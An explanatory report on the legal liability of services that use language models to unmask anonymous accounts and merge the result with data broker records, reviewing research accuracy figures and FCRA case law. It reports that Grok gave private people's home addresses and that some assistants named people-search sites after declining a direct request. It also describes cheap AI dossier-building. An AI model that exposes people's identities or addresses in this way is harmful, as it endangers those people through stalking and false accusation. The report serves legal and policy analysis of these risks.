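# Who is liable when AI inference is combined with purchased personal data

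## The companies involved and the example used here

Some services take a small amount of material, such as an anonymous social media account, and use a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to work out who is behind it or what that person is like. They then add facts from a data broker's database, such as a home address, an employer, or the names of relatives. A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship.

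Liability is hard to assign because several companies contribute to a report. One produces the name, another sells the address, and a third combines them. The report may name the wrong person, or name the right person to someone who means them harm. No United States statute was written for this combination, so lawyers rely on consumer-reporting law (chiefly the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, or FCRA), state data broker laws, and older claims such as defamation. How any of these applies depends on what each company did.

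### What data brokers sell

Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, asked volunteers to request their own files from the largest data brokers under new state laws that give people that right. It shared the files with the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup. The resulting investigation, The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), focuses on Acxiom, an Arkansas broker that sent back unusually useful detail. Tracey Reed, a nonprofit worker in Oregon, received 58 pages covering Reed's supposed income, jobs, education, online shopping, charitable giving, and location by latitude and longitude. Reed said much of it was wrong.

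Much of such a file consists of inferences, which are conclusions about a person that no source states outright. Across the files, the reporters counted more than 3,000 categories of prediction, from "alcohol usage" to the likelihood, on a scale of 1 to 100, of being in the market for a Tesla Cybertruck. The companion piece, The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), describes how brokers estimate what someone earns or is worth from where they live, what they have bought before and what similar consumers are worth. One file listed six different guesses at the same person's age.

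Guesses and facts are hard to separate in health data. Acxiom states in its *U.S. Data Product Privacy Notices*, effective June 2026, that its marketing products contain no information "identifying or revealing" a person's physical or mental health condition. Yet the files included a predicted body mass index percentile and the odds of getting a mammogram. The Markup reports that brokers sell health inferences to insurers and drug companies. Perhaps Acxiom does not count a predicted score as information revealing a condition. That distinction matters more when a language model makes the predictions.

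Acxiom's listed sources are fairly mundane: property and tax assessor records, professional licences, voter rolls where the law allows, surveys, telephone companies, identifying details from credit bureaus, and other data brokers. Device identifiers, such as a phone's advertising ID, a smart television's tracking number or a home IP address, link these records to online behaviour. Joffe-Block (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant*, that brokers also buy data from phone apps and web browsers. Because brokers buy from one another, an error can pass through several companies before anyone acts on it. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *What are data brokers and people search sites?*, people will often struggle to find out how a broker got their information.

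The Acxiom files listed more than 100 companies as buyers, including GEICO, State Farm, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and General Motors. Consumer Reports disclosed that its membership arm also uses broker data. Police departments and federal agencies buy data from the wider industry, including phone location data in bulk, according to Joffe-Block. The Joint Economic Committee Minority (2026), the minority-party members of a US congressional committee, listed employment and tenant screening, marketing, and identity verification among the purposes for which personal information is traded.

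Acxiom would be an odd supplier for a service that identifies anonymous people, because it requires business clients to sign a contract, designs its data products for marketing and does not sell to individual consumers. Two other kinds of broker fit better. The first is investigative databases, which serve police, lawyers, insurers and private detectives. TransUnion, best known as a credit bureau, sells one called TLOxp and advertises identity records for over 630 million US adults, plus 5 billion criminal records. The country has fewer than 300 million living adults, so the first figure must include many dead people or duplicates.

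People-search sites are data brokers that sell profiles of named individuals to the public. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) describes how the sites scrape and digitise public records, link them to a particular person and sell the result for a few dollars or even cents, rarely with any serious check on the buyer. Abusers have used these sites for decades to find the people they want to hurt. A court file in a county building was always public, but somebody had to know which county, go there and ask for it. Sherman argues that removing those steps changes the risk even though the record is the same.

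### One report, from the account to the address

Suppose an employer notices an anonymous account whose owner writes about having applied for a job there. The employer wants to identify the owner before making any offers, so it becomes the customer of an integrator, a company that combines a language model with purchased data and sells the result.

The integrator gathers the account's public posts and sends them to a model provider, the company that trained the model and runs it as a hosted service. The model infers that the account holder is a recently divorced paediatric nurse in their mid-thirties who lives near Dayton, though none of this is explicit in the posts. The model then proposes a name, perhaps with the help of web searches. Naming the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account is called attribution, and every later step depends on it.

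Next the integrator sends the name, rough age and city to a data seller, the broker or people-search site that supplies its records. Ping Identity's *TransUnion TLOxp Connector*, the technical documentation for another product, describes a similar exchange. A client's software submits details such as a name and date of birth, and TransUnion looks for a person who fits, then returns an overall match score and a score for each detail. Ping Identity built the connector to check people who openly state who they are, but an integrator could use the same kind of lookup on a name that a model has guessed. In the example, the data seller returns an address, relatives and past employers. The integrator merges everything into one document and sells it to the employer. The identified person is whoever the document names or describes, rightly or wrongly.

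The match score can mislead because it measures how well the broker's record agrees with a query that came from the model. If the model guessed "Dayton, mid-thirties" and settled on the wrong nurse, that nurse's record will still match well. The address and relatives will be correct for that nurse, who did not write the account. A customer who sees so much correct detail may understandably trust the name, although the detail is no evidence that the nurse wrote the account.

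A report is entirely right only if the model gives the right name, the record belongs to that person and not a namesake, and the record itself is correct. The probability of a correct report is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If each probability were 90% (an invented figure), about 73 reports in 100 would be entirely right.

Knowledge is also split among the parties. The model provider's systems process the posts and the guess but do not need to receive the address. The data seller receives a query about a named person, and nothing in it shows that the name came from a model or that the person was anonymous an hour earlier. The customer knows what the report is for. Only the integrator handles both the guess and the record, and the identified person may not know about any of this.

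### Four arrangements

That chain has a separate company at every link, but companies can divide the work quite differently and still produce the same report.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Where the personal records come from | Who combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator with a hosted model | Model provider | Data seller, under licence | Integrator |
| Data seller with a built-in model | Data seller, often with an outside AI company | Its own database, sometimes plus the web | Data seller |
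| General assistant | Model provider | Web pages, including people-search sites | Model provider's product, at the user's request |
| Open-weight model | Customer | Data seller or the web | Customer |

**Integrator with a hosted model.** The separate parts of this arrangement are better documented publicly than the combination. The Ping Identity connector brings licensed broker records into another company's software, but it does so for identity checks. The documented steps don't include a language model, though nothing technical prevents adding one.

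Some data sellers build a model into their product, and this arrangement is well documented because they advertise it. Thomson Reuters' *CLEAR Investigate* is an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself) built on the company's CLEAR records database. According to the company's *CLEAR Investigate. Your questions answered*, when an investigator types a question, the agent picks the sources, searches several at once, analyses the relationships between what it finds, writes a summary and suggests next steps. The sources include phone records, arrest and incarceration data, sanctions lists and social media. A related tool, CLEAR Social Media Insights, connects usernames and email addresses, which is close to the first step in the employer's search.

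The product therefore draws on both a commercial database and the open web. Thomson Reuters keeps an audit trail of every search and says that human experts review the output and reach the final conclusion. It also mentions contracts with third-party AI partners, so the product may well use an outside provider's model, even though it looks like the work of one company.

Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, is testing a prototype called InquiryIQ that only partly fits this description. The tool starts from a possible match in Clearview's own database of faces. Lacsina, relaying WIRED's reporting in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, writes that an AI assistant then searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*,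 presents the tool as a step from recognising faces to "identity intelligence". As of September 2026, Clearview had not released it to police, and the company says a human would have to verify whatever the assistant found. Clearview also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator reached a conclusion, which is a reasonable point because a detective's own web searches may leave no record.

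Lacsina describes web searches and mentions no purchased records. By that description, InquiryIQ involves no data seller. However, the open web contains some broker data, because people-search sites publish some of their profiles on ordinary web pages.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of a general assistant. The technology publication Futurism entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, each with little more than the word "address". As Sherman recounts, Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 people and current work addresses for four more, and it attributed some of the home addresses to a data broker. Nobody in that exchange needed to buy a record, and no integrator was involved unless the model provider counts as one.

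Sherman put a more general request for someone's home address to Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI in January 2026, and all four declined. But when Sherman asked where else one might find an address, Gemini named four people-search services and described one as free. ChatGPT at first mentioned such services only as a category, then named ten when asked. Sherman tested the then-current versions only briefly and did not try to trick them into complying, so the results are probably better evidence of the models' default behavior than of what a determined user could get.

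**Open-weight model.** Some model providers let anyone download their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A customer can then run the model on their own machine. The provider has no log of the customer's requests and no way to stop them from using the model.

Personal records can reach such a customer through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants call outside tools and databases directly. Several sellers of personal data already support MCP. MCPBundles' *People Data Labs* offers a connector to nearly 3 billion profiles of people, usable from any software that follows the standard. Vinkius, which lists a similar connector, says it returns a full professional profile from just an email address, phone number or social media link, and handles up to 100 records per request. Customers supply their own access key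 from People Data Labs. A customer with a downloaded model, compatible software and a key can therefore assemble the combination without anyone selling it as a finished product.

The same kind of connector also works with hosted assistants. ReverseContact's *Connect AI agents (MCP)* explains how to link its people-lookup data to Claude or ChatGPT, with the same data and credits as its ordinary service. RelPro admits only users from organisations that are already its clients. These sellers deal mostly in business contacts for sales teams, which is less invasive than selling home addresses. But a connector lets the customer do the integrator's job in a chat window, so a court looking for the company that "combined" the data may find only the customer, the model provider and the data seller.

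### The example service

This report uses one hypothetical service to show how the law treats these roles. An American integrator runs 10,000 searches a year, using a hosted model and licensed broker records. Each search starts from an anonymous account and produces at most one person's name.

| Customers | Searches per year |
|---|---|
| Employers | 4,000 |
| Landlords | 3,000 |
| Private individuals | 3,000 |
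| Total | 10,000 |

The integrator puts every search through the same process and sells the same kind of report, so an employer who turns down an applicant, a landlord who refuses a tenant and a private individual looking for a former partner might all have nearly identical reports. Their different purposes matter a lot legally because the FCRA defines a "consumer report" partly by its use or expected use.

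The integrator's mix of customers may also conflict with its supply contracts. Thomson Reuters, for example, forbids customers to use its data in establishing anyone's eligibility for employment or housing, and limits access to vetted professionals. If the example service's licence had the same terms, screening job applicants and tenants would breach it, and up to 7,000 of the 10,000 searches are for customers who do this. The 3,000 searches for private individuals would breach the vetting rule. A people-search site might supply data with less vetting, but those 3,000 searches are also the most likely to include searches by the stalkers and abusive former partners Sherman warns about.

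The integrator has contracts with its model provider, its data seller and its customers. The identified person has signed none of these contracts, so they have to seek a remedy under statutes and the general law of civil wrongs.

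## How accurately language models identify people

How often a model names the wrong person matters for most of the legal questions, including whether a company met its accuracy duties and how many people could sue. Researchers have measured this error rate several times since early 2026, though mostly on people who were fairly easy to find.

### Naming the person behind an account

The experiment closest to the example is in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed to know who owned each account so they could check the answers, so they selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, personal web addresses, social media handles and other details that directly identified them. An AI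 agent then used the summary to search the web and either proposed a name or abstained.

The agent gave the right name for 226 accounts and the wrong name for 25, and abstained on 86. (These add up to 337, so one account is missing from the published figures.) It correctly named 67% of the people searched for (recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4. Precision matters more to people at risk of a false accusation, because an abstention exposes nobody.

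The team also ran two smaller tests on Reddit. Among 25 academics, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly, a precision of only 72%. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 26. Many of the career posts discussed software in general terms and mentioned no employer or project, which probably explains the low recall.

All these people were easier to find than a typical anonymous poster. Someone who links a LinkedIn page to an account is not trying to hide, and probably writes more freely about work and home. The edited text also kept universities, locations, hobbies and the names of colleagues, which someone afraid of being recognised might never mention.

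Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for real anonymous accounts, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar, because a well-calibrated system should abstain when it finds too little evidence. That is plausible, but the result for the academics is some evidence against it. Five of the 18 names were wrong even though these people weren't hiding either, but 18 names are too few to settle the question.

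One test did use people whose names the researchers didn't know. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The researchers ran their agent on 33 of them, and it proposed 11 names. The researchers had no answer key to check these against, but they judged nine to be right and found that the other two conflicted with the interviews.

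### Choosing from a list of candidates

An agent that searches the web gives one result, and nobody can easily tell how much of it is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a more controlled matching test with four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model turns a person's posts into a summary of identifying details.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates.
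3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares those candidates with the person and picks one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in the match and gives no answer if the score is below a chosen cutoff.

The test was to find the accounts of 987 people among about 89,000 Hacker News users, starting from their LinkedIn profiles. This is the reverse of the example, because the searcher knows the person and wants the account. An employer with many CVs might well prefer to search this way.

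For comparison, the team adapted a 2008 method that had linked anonymized Netflix ratings to public film reviews. At 99% precision, the older method found 0.1% of the accounts. The search stage alone found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised that to 45.1%. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so newer models may do better.

Recall also falls as the list of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it was 82% with 100 candidates and 55% with 89,000. An employer who gave the integrator a shortlist of applicants would therefore make the task much easier. But every person in this test had an account in the list. If none of the applicants wrote the posts, any name the system picks from the shortlist is wrong.

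People who write more are also easier to match. In another test, the system tried to link two halves of each person's activity for 9,781 Reddit users, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users whose two halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) went back to the Netflix ratings and gave the models only two slightly altered ratings per person, with 1,000 candidates to choose from. GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the older method. Claude 4.5's accuracy was 53.3%, slightly below the older method's, so an integrator's choice of model can make a large difference to accuracy.

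The same team also used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. It chose 40 histories in which the user repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access correctly identified 10 of these users, as far as the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the team picked promising histories from about 1.6 million, the 25% success rate doesn't apply to search histories in general.

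Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 apparently harmless analysis tasks that did not ask for a name, and it linked the records to the right individual in 16 of 20 constructed cases. An integrator could therefore receive a name after asking only for a summary, which complicates any claim that it never meant to identify anyone.

### Writing style and inferred traits

The methods above rely mainly on what people write about, while stylometry is the analysis of how they write, including their sentence structure and their use of common small words. In the PAN shared tasks, research teams use the same texts to test whether their programs can tell if two documents were written by the same person. According to Lermen and colleagues, these tests use collections of about 100 authors, and researchers in the field try to prevent programs from matching documents by topic.

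That is a much narrower task than finding one author among everyone online. To identify the nurse by writing style, the integrator would first need something the nurse had written under their real name. Writing style may therefore be more useful for checking a proposed name than for finding one.

A model can also describe a person without naming them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system in which one agent directs others to retrieve a person's posts, infer traits and refine the conclusions. Lermen and colleagues put its reported accuracy at 85% to 92%. Du's team searched LinkedIn by hand to get from a profile to a real identity.

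Those percentages are for single traits, and a report usually contains several. The model in the example inferred four traits of the account holder (divorce, job, age and location). If each inference had an 85% to 92% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all four were right would be 52% to 72%.

### The falling cost of an investigation

Gathering scattered public records used to take enough work to protect most people from being investigated. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (December 2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues tested how much of it is left. They built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and ran it on consenting volunteers.

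Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, describes a test in which three private investigators and an AI agent answered 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. They got 55% of the answers right in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16 and got 78% right for $70.

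The sample of seven volunteers was small, and the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit anyone's street, which they might do in a real case. Even so, the agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

The researchers also produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs and completed the questionnaire rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate of how long a human would need to do the same work was 30 hours. Almost 97% of these volunteers found at least one error. A closer check of the material on 20 volunteers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

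Even a low error rate can produce harmful claims in a long document. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. If 3% of the claims in a hypothetical 300-claim dossier were false, that would be nine false claims, and at the reported rate about one of them could cause serious harm.

Planting false clues may not make people hard to identify again. 爱范儿 describes one volunteer for whom the researchers planted decoys, including a changed birth year and a fictional girlfriend thanked in a paper. The agent detected that someone was deliberately adding misleading information, and the fictional girlfriend increased its costs by 5%.

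Courts have sometimes protected this kind of obscurity. Paleka and colleagues cite the 2014 European ruling that made Google delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. They also cite US decisions that treat long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if anyone could have seen each movement. But the Fourth Amendment applies to the government, so it gives the nurse no direct claim against a private integrator.

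The example service would spend $10,000 to $40,000 a year on its 10,000 attempts to name someone, at $1 to $4 per search. The same number of searches would cost $2.84 million at the investigators' average of $284. The comparison is rough because the two experiments set different tasks. Still, a landlord who would never hire an investigator might easily pay for a cheap report.

### Which experiments used purchased data

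| Source | Starting point | Result | Purchased data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Posts without a name, or a LinkedIn profile | A name, or a matching account | No |
| Ko and colleagues | Ratings, search histories and other records without names | A matching record or a name | No |
| PAN shared tasks | Two texts | Whether one person wrote both | No |
| Du and colleagues | Posts from pseudonymous accounts | Inferred traits | No |
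| Paleka and colleagues | A known name | A dossier | Yes, commercial look-up services |

Antipov says that some of the look-up services in the last row search data from past leaks, and does not mention people-search sites. The agent in that experiment also started with a name and enough detail to tell the person from namesakes, so the experiment mostly tests what an integrator does after attribution, although the agent did find some volunteers' anonymous accounts. None of these experiments goes from an anonymous account to a name and then to a broker's record, so the error rate of the complete service is unknown.

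### Errors in 10,000 searches

At the Hacker News rates, the example service would return about 6,690 right names and 740 wrong names a year, and would abstain about 2,570 times. The abstentions include the account missing from the published figures. If the errors fell evenly across customers, employers would receive about 300 of the wrong names, and landlords and private individuals about 220 each. About 520 applicants for jobs or homes could then have someone else's posts held against them each year.

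These figures assume that the agent could, in principle, find every account holder. Some people leave so little online that no search would lead to them. The share who can be found is the base rate, and precision depends heavily on it. Lermen and colleagues give a formula, which in simpler notation is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + pW + (1-p)F}$$

Here *p* is the share of people who can be found. Among those people, *R* is the rate at which the agent gives the right name and *W* is the rate at which it gives a wrong one. *F* is the rate at which the agent names somebody, always wrongly, when the real person cannot be found.

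Suppose the agent gives wrong names at the same 7.4% rate in both groups, so that the yearly total stays at 740. The right names fall with the base rate:

| Share who can be found | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,690 | 740 | 90% |
| 50% | 3,345 | 740 | 82% |
| 10% | 669 | 740 | 47% |

With one findable person in ten, most of the names are wrong, although the agent is no worse at its job.

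The 7.4% rate of wrong names could be too low for people who can't be found. In the Hacker News test, the agent failed to find the right person for 112 accounts and named somebody else for 25 of them, or 22%. If half the accounts belonged to people who can't be found, and the agent named a wrong person for 22% of those, the service would give about 1,490 wrong names and its precision would fall to 69%. But the agent may be more likely to abstain when an account has very few clues.

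An integrator can reduce wrong names by setting a stricter cutoff. If the matching test's rates applied to 10,000 searches, a cutoff for 90% precision would give about 5,420 right names and 600 wrong ones, while a cutoff for 99% would give 4,510 right and about 46 wrong. The stricter cutoff would benefit people who would otherwise be wrongly named, but an integrator that charges only when it finds a name would lose revenue.

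The base rate also affects the cutoff. In a simulation based on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues could keep precision at 90% when only one account in 10,000 had a match, but recall fell to about 9%. An integrator would need test accounts that resemble its customers' real searches to set the cutoff, because accuracy on people who publish their LinkedIn pages is weak evidence of accuracy on people who are hiding.

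### Wrong person, wrong trait, wrong record

When a report names the wrong person, usually everything it says about the account holder is wrong, even if the address is correct for the person named. The Hacker News and Reddit tests measure this error. It starts with the model's wrong guess and reaches the customer because the integrator set a cutoff that allowed the guess.

The model can also identify the right person but draw a false conclusion about them. 爱范儿 describes a dossier that wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a career. Such errors are hard to catch by checking sources. If a report wrongly says the nurse recently divorced, a customer may find nothing online that confirms or contradicts it.

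In the remaining case, the model names the right person but the integrator attaches somebody else's broker record, perhaps that of a namesake in the same city. None of these experiments measured how often this happens. The closest example is a dossier in which the agent found a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat and identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. If 1% of the 6,690 correctly named people were matched to the wrong record, the example service would sell about 67 faulty reports a year.

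A wrong record can harm two people. The nurse might lose a job over a namesake's criminal conviction, while the namesake's home address goes to a customer who was looking for the nurse. The model made no mistake in that case, so the integrator's query and the data seller's reply would be the main evidence of which company caused the error.

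## Testing whether the output is a consumer report

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 because companies were compiling files on people, often without their knowledge, that could lead to them being denied a loan or a job. The FCRA puts duties on any "consumer reporting agency" and gives people rights over each "consumer report" it supplies. A company outside both definitions has very few duties under the statute, so an integrator's lawyers will probably argue first that neither definition applies.

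Under 15 U.S.C. 1681a(d), a consumer report is a communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that meets two conditions. First, the information must bear on how good a credit risk a person is, or on their character, reputation, personal traits or way of life. Second, it must be used, expected to be used or collected, at least partly, to help decide whether the person is eligible for consumer credit or insurance, for a job, or for another purpose that the statute authorises.

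Under 1681a(f), a consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, usually for a fee, "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". This definition is circular, because a consumer report must itself come from a consumer reporting agency. In practice, courts look closely at how the business intended its information to be used.

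### Whether a guess counts as information

The model's conclusion in the example, that a nurse recently divorced, would have fit easily into a consumer file in 1970. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* recounts that Senator William Proxmire, introducing the bill, told the Senate that one company held files on 45 million people. The files included notes on drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, he said, and the company had collected much of this by talking to neighbours.

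The definition of a consumer report covers "any information", so it can include a model's conclusion even if, as an integrator might argue, that conclusion is only a guess. A neighbour's opinion that somebody drinks too much is also a guess. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) points out that courts have long applied the FCRA to reports containing interviews and opinions, and that using an algorithm does not by itself take a report outside the statute.

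A name is harder to classify as a consumer report, because a name and address alone tell an employer little about anyone's character. But an attribution connects the name to everything the account holder wrote, so the employer comes to believe that a particular nurse complained about managers or described a divorce. That bears on the nurse's reputation even if the attribution is wrong. An integrator that returned only a name would have a somewhat better argument that its output is not a consumer report, but the customer supplied the account and already knows what the posts say.

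### The same report for three customers

The employer's searches are the easiest to classify. The FCRA defines "employment purposes" as evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention, and the employer in the example wants to identify the account holder before making any offers.

Since 2003, the definition of a consumer report has generally excluded communications to an employer investigating suspected misconduct by its staff, provided the employer keeps them confidential. An employer trying to identify which employee runs an account that criticises it might rely on this exception, although criticising an employer isn't necessarily misconduct. The exception would not cover a report on a job applicant's old posts.

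Tenant screening is nearly as clear a case. The statute authorises reports for a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer started, and Law360's *Compliance Steps To Take As FCRA Enforcement Widens* (2025) notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats background reports on prospective tenants as consumer reports.

A private individual looking for a former partner is not deciding whether that person is eligible for anything, so a report used for that search can fall outside the FCRA even if it contains very personal information. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022) describes a suit over risk scores that retailers bought about their customers. The scores allegedly drew on purchase histories and social media, but the court held that they were not consumer reports because they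 had no bearing on eligibility for credit.

Because of the word "collected", a person identified in a private search could argue that the information was consumer report information before the private individual bought it. The integrator gathers the same material for every customer, partly so that it can sell to employers and landlords. *Phillips v. Grendahl*, a 2002 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, gives that argument some support. A woman had hired a detective agency to check up on her daughter's fiancé, and the agency bought a report on him. The court held that the report was a consumer report and that her suspicion of him was not a lawful reason to obtain it.

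| | Employer | Landlord | Private individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision the report may affect | Hiring | Letting a home | Usually none about eligibility |
| Consumer report? | Very likely | Very likely | Arguable |
| Lawful reason to obtain one? | Yes, with the applicant's written permission | Yes, if the person has applied | Usually no |

If the FCRA covers reports produced for private searches, the integrator can hardly sell them to private individuals at all, but if it does not, the statute does not prevent their sale to a stalker.

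At the Hacker News rates used earlier, employers and landlords would receive about 5,200 reports a year that name somebody, about 520 of which would name the wrong person.

### Assembling, evaluating and supplying software

The integrator appears to do everything in the definition of a consumer reporting agency. It charges a fee, runs searches regularly, assembles posts and purchased records, and uses a model to evaluate which person fits them. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) explains that the definition covers far more than credit bureaus.

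The integrator's best response is that it sells software and its customers do the assembling. FTC staff accepted a version of this argument in 1997, when they concluded that a company selling software for compiling consumer report information and removing duplicates was not a consumer reporting agency, because the company itself assembled and evaluated nothing (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*).

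The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reasoned similarly in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, licensed software that lenders used to assess loan applications. The software wrongly treated a couple's earlier short sale as a foreclosure. The majority held that the lenders, not Fannie Mae, assembled and evaluated information when they used the software, and that Fannie Mae's purpose was to make it easier to buy mortgages.

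Polenberg (2026), a trial lawyer who represents businesses, makes the same case for AI companies in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. Polenberg suggests that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled how the system ran. These are sensible questions, but the answers all count against the example integrator, which gathers the posts and records, sets the cutoff for giving a name, and sends a finished document to the customer.

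Polenberg also argues that AI tools fall outside the statute because they produce output only when a user asks for it. That argument seems too broad. It would also exempt a conventional background-check company, which runs a check only when an employer orders one, and nobody doubts that the FCRA can apply to such a company.

Still, the software argument could succeed if the companies divided the work differently. An employer that downloads an open-weight model, buys records and runs the search itself does not supply a report to a third party. There may then be no consumer report unless the data seller is a consumer reporting agency. The nurse could lose the job because of the same wrong guess and have no FCRA rights.

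### Intent, and why disclaimers fail

Data sellers often forbid customers to use their data to judge job applicants or tenants. Such a ban protected Thomson Reuters in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019). Georgia's public health department had turned down Lindsay Kidd for a job after a search of CLEAR, the records database behind the AI agent described earlier, wrongly showed a theft conviction. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency because it did not intend CLEAR to supply consumer reports. The company had banned that use in its contracts, repeated the ban to subscribers and taken steps to enforce it.

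The people-search site Spokeo combined online and offline data into profiles that could include a person's hobbies, ethnicity, religion and social media activity. According to the FTC, it marketed these profiles to recruiters and human resources departments as a way to screen applicants. In 2010, Spokeo changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use its profiles for purposes covered by the FCRA. But the FTC alleged that Spokeo didn't cut off existing customers who had signed up for those purposes, or otherwise make sure they stopped using the profiles that way. In 2012, Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle the charges.

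Kistler and Bhaumik cite the FTC's 2013 guidance about a background-screening app, which repeated the point. The guidance's title ended "just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough".

In 2023, the people-search sites Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle a case that included FCRA charges. The FTC alleged that they had promoted reports for screening tenants and employees despite terms that prohibited this. Law360 notes the allegation that Instant Checkmate had supplied consumer reports to people with no permissible purpose, meaning a reason for which the FCRA allows a report to be supplied.

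Both cases settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right about the disclaimers. Its position is still consistent with *Kidd*. A ban is good evidence of intent when the seller's conduct matches it, but weak evidence when the seller advertises the banned use or knowingly profits from it. The example integrator sells 7,000 searches a year to employers and landlords, so it would have difficulty claiming that it never expected them to screen people.

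The data seller is in a better position if its licence bans screening and it enforces the ban. But if its account manager knows that the integrator's main customers are employers, the data seller would look much more like Spokeo, and it could be a consumer reporting agency itself.

### The LinkedIn and Eightfold cases

*Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015) went in favour of the company. LinkedIn sold employers a "Reference Searches" feature that listed people who might have worked with an applicant, without telling the applicant. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a* sets out the four reasons a magistrate judge gave for dismissing the claim:

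- The FCRA excludes reports based solely on "transactions or experiences" between the person and the company making the report. The applicants had given LinkedIn their work histories so that it could publish them.
- LinkedIn gathered the data mainly to help its members share information, and so was not acting as a consumer reporting agency.
- The results did not show that the applicants actually knew the possible references, so the list said nothing about the applicants' own character or way of life.
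- Employers used the feature to find people to talk to, which the judge treated as separate from deciding whom to hire.

The decision offers the example integrator little protection. The nurse has never dealt with the integrator and chose to post anonymously, so the service works against the nurse's wishes about sharing information. The report also states conclusions about the nurse directly. The integrator could call its report only a lead for employers to investigate, an argument that resembles LinkedIn's successful fourth point, but the definition requires only that the report serve as one factor in a decision. LinkedIn's victory was also limited, because the judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

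The closest pending case is *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which two job applicants filed in California in January 2026. Eightfold sells hiring software to large employers, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests it could be the first suit to claim that an AI tool may lead to an FCRA violation.

Kistler and Bhaumik describe a three-step process. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's CV. The software then calculates factors such as overlapping skills and the applicant's likely future job titles. Finally, it combines these into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, using patterns from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. The applicants say employers often review only people with high scores.

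The complaint alleges that Eightfold supplements CVs with data from public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It also cites Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences about an applicant's behaviour, attitudes and intelligence among the data the company uses. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples of labels the software applies. The applicants also allege that Eightfold used their location data and device activity, but only "upon information and belief", so they have yet to produce evidence for this.

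Eightfold denies the allegations, and in April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says that employers build its software into their own systems and that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use.

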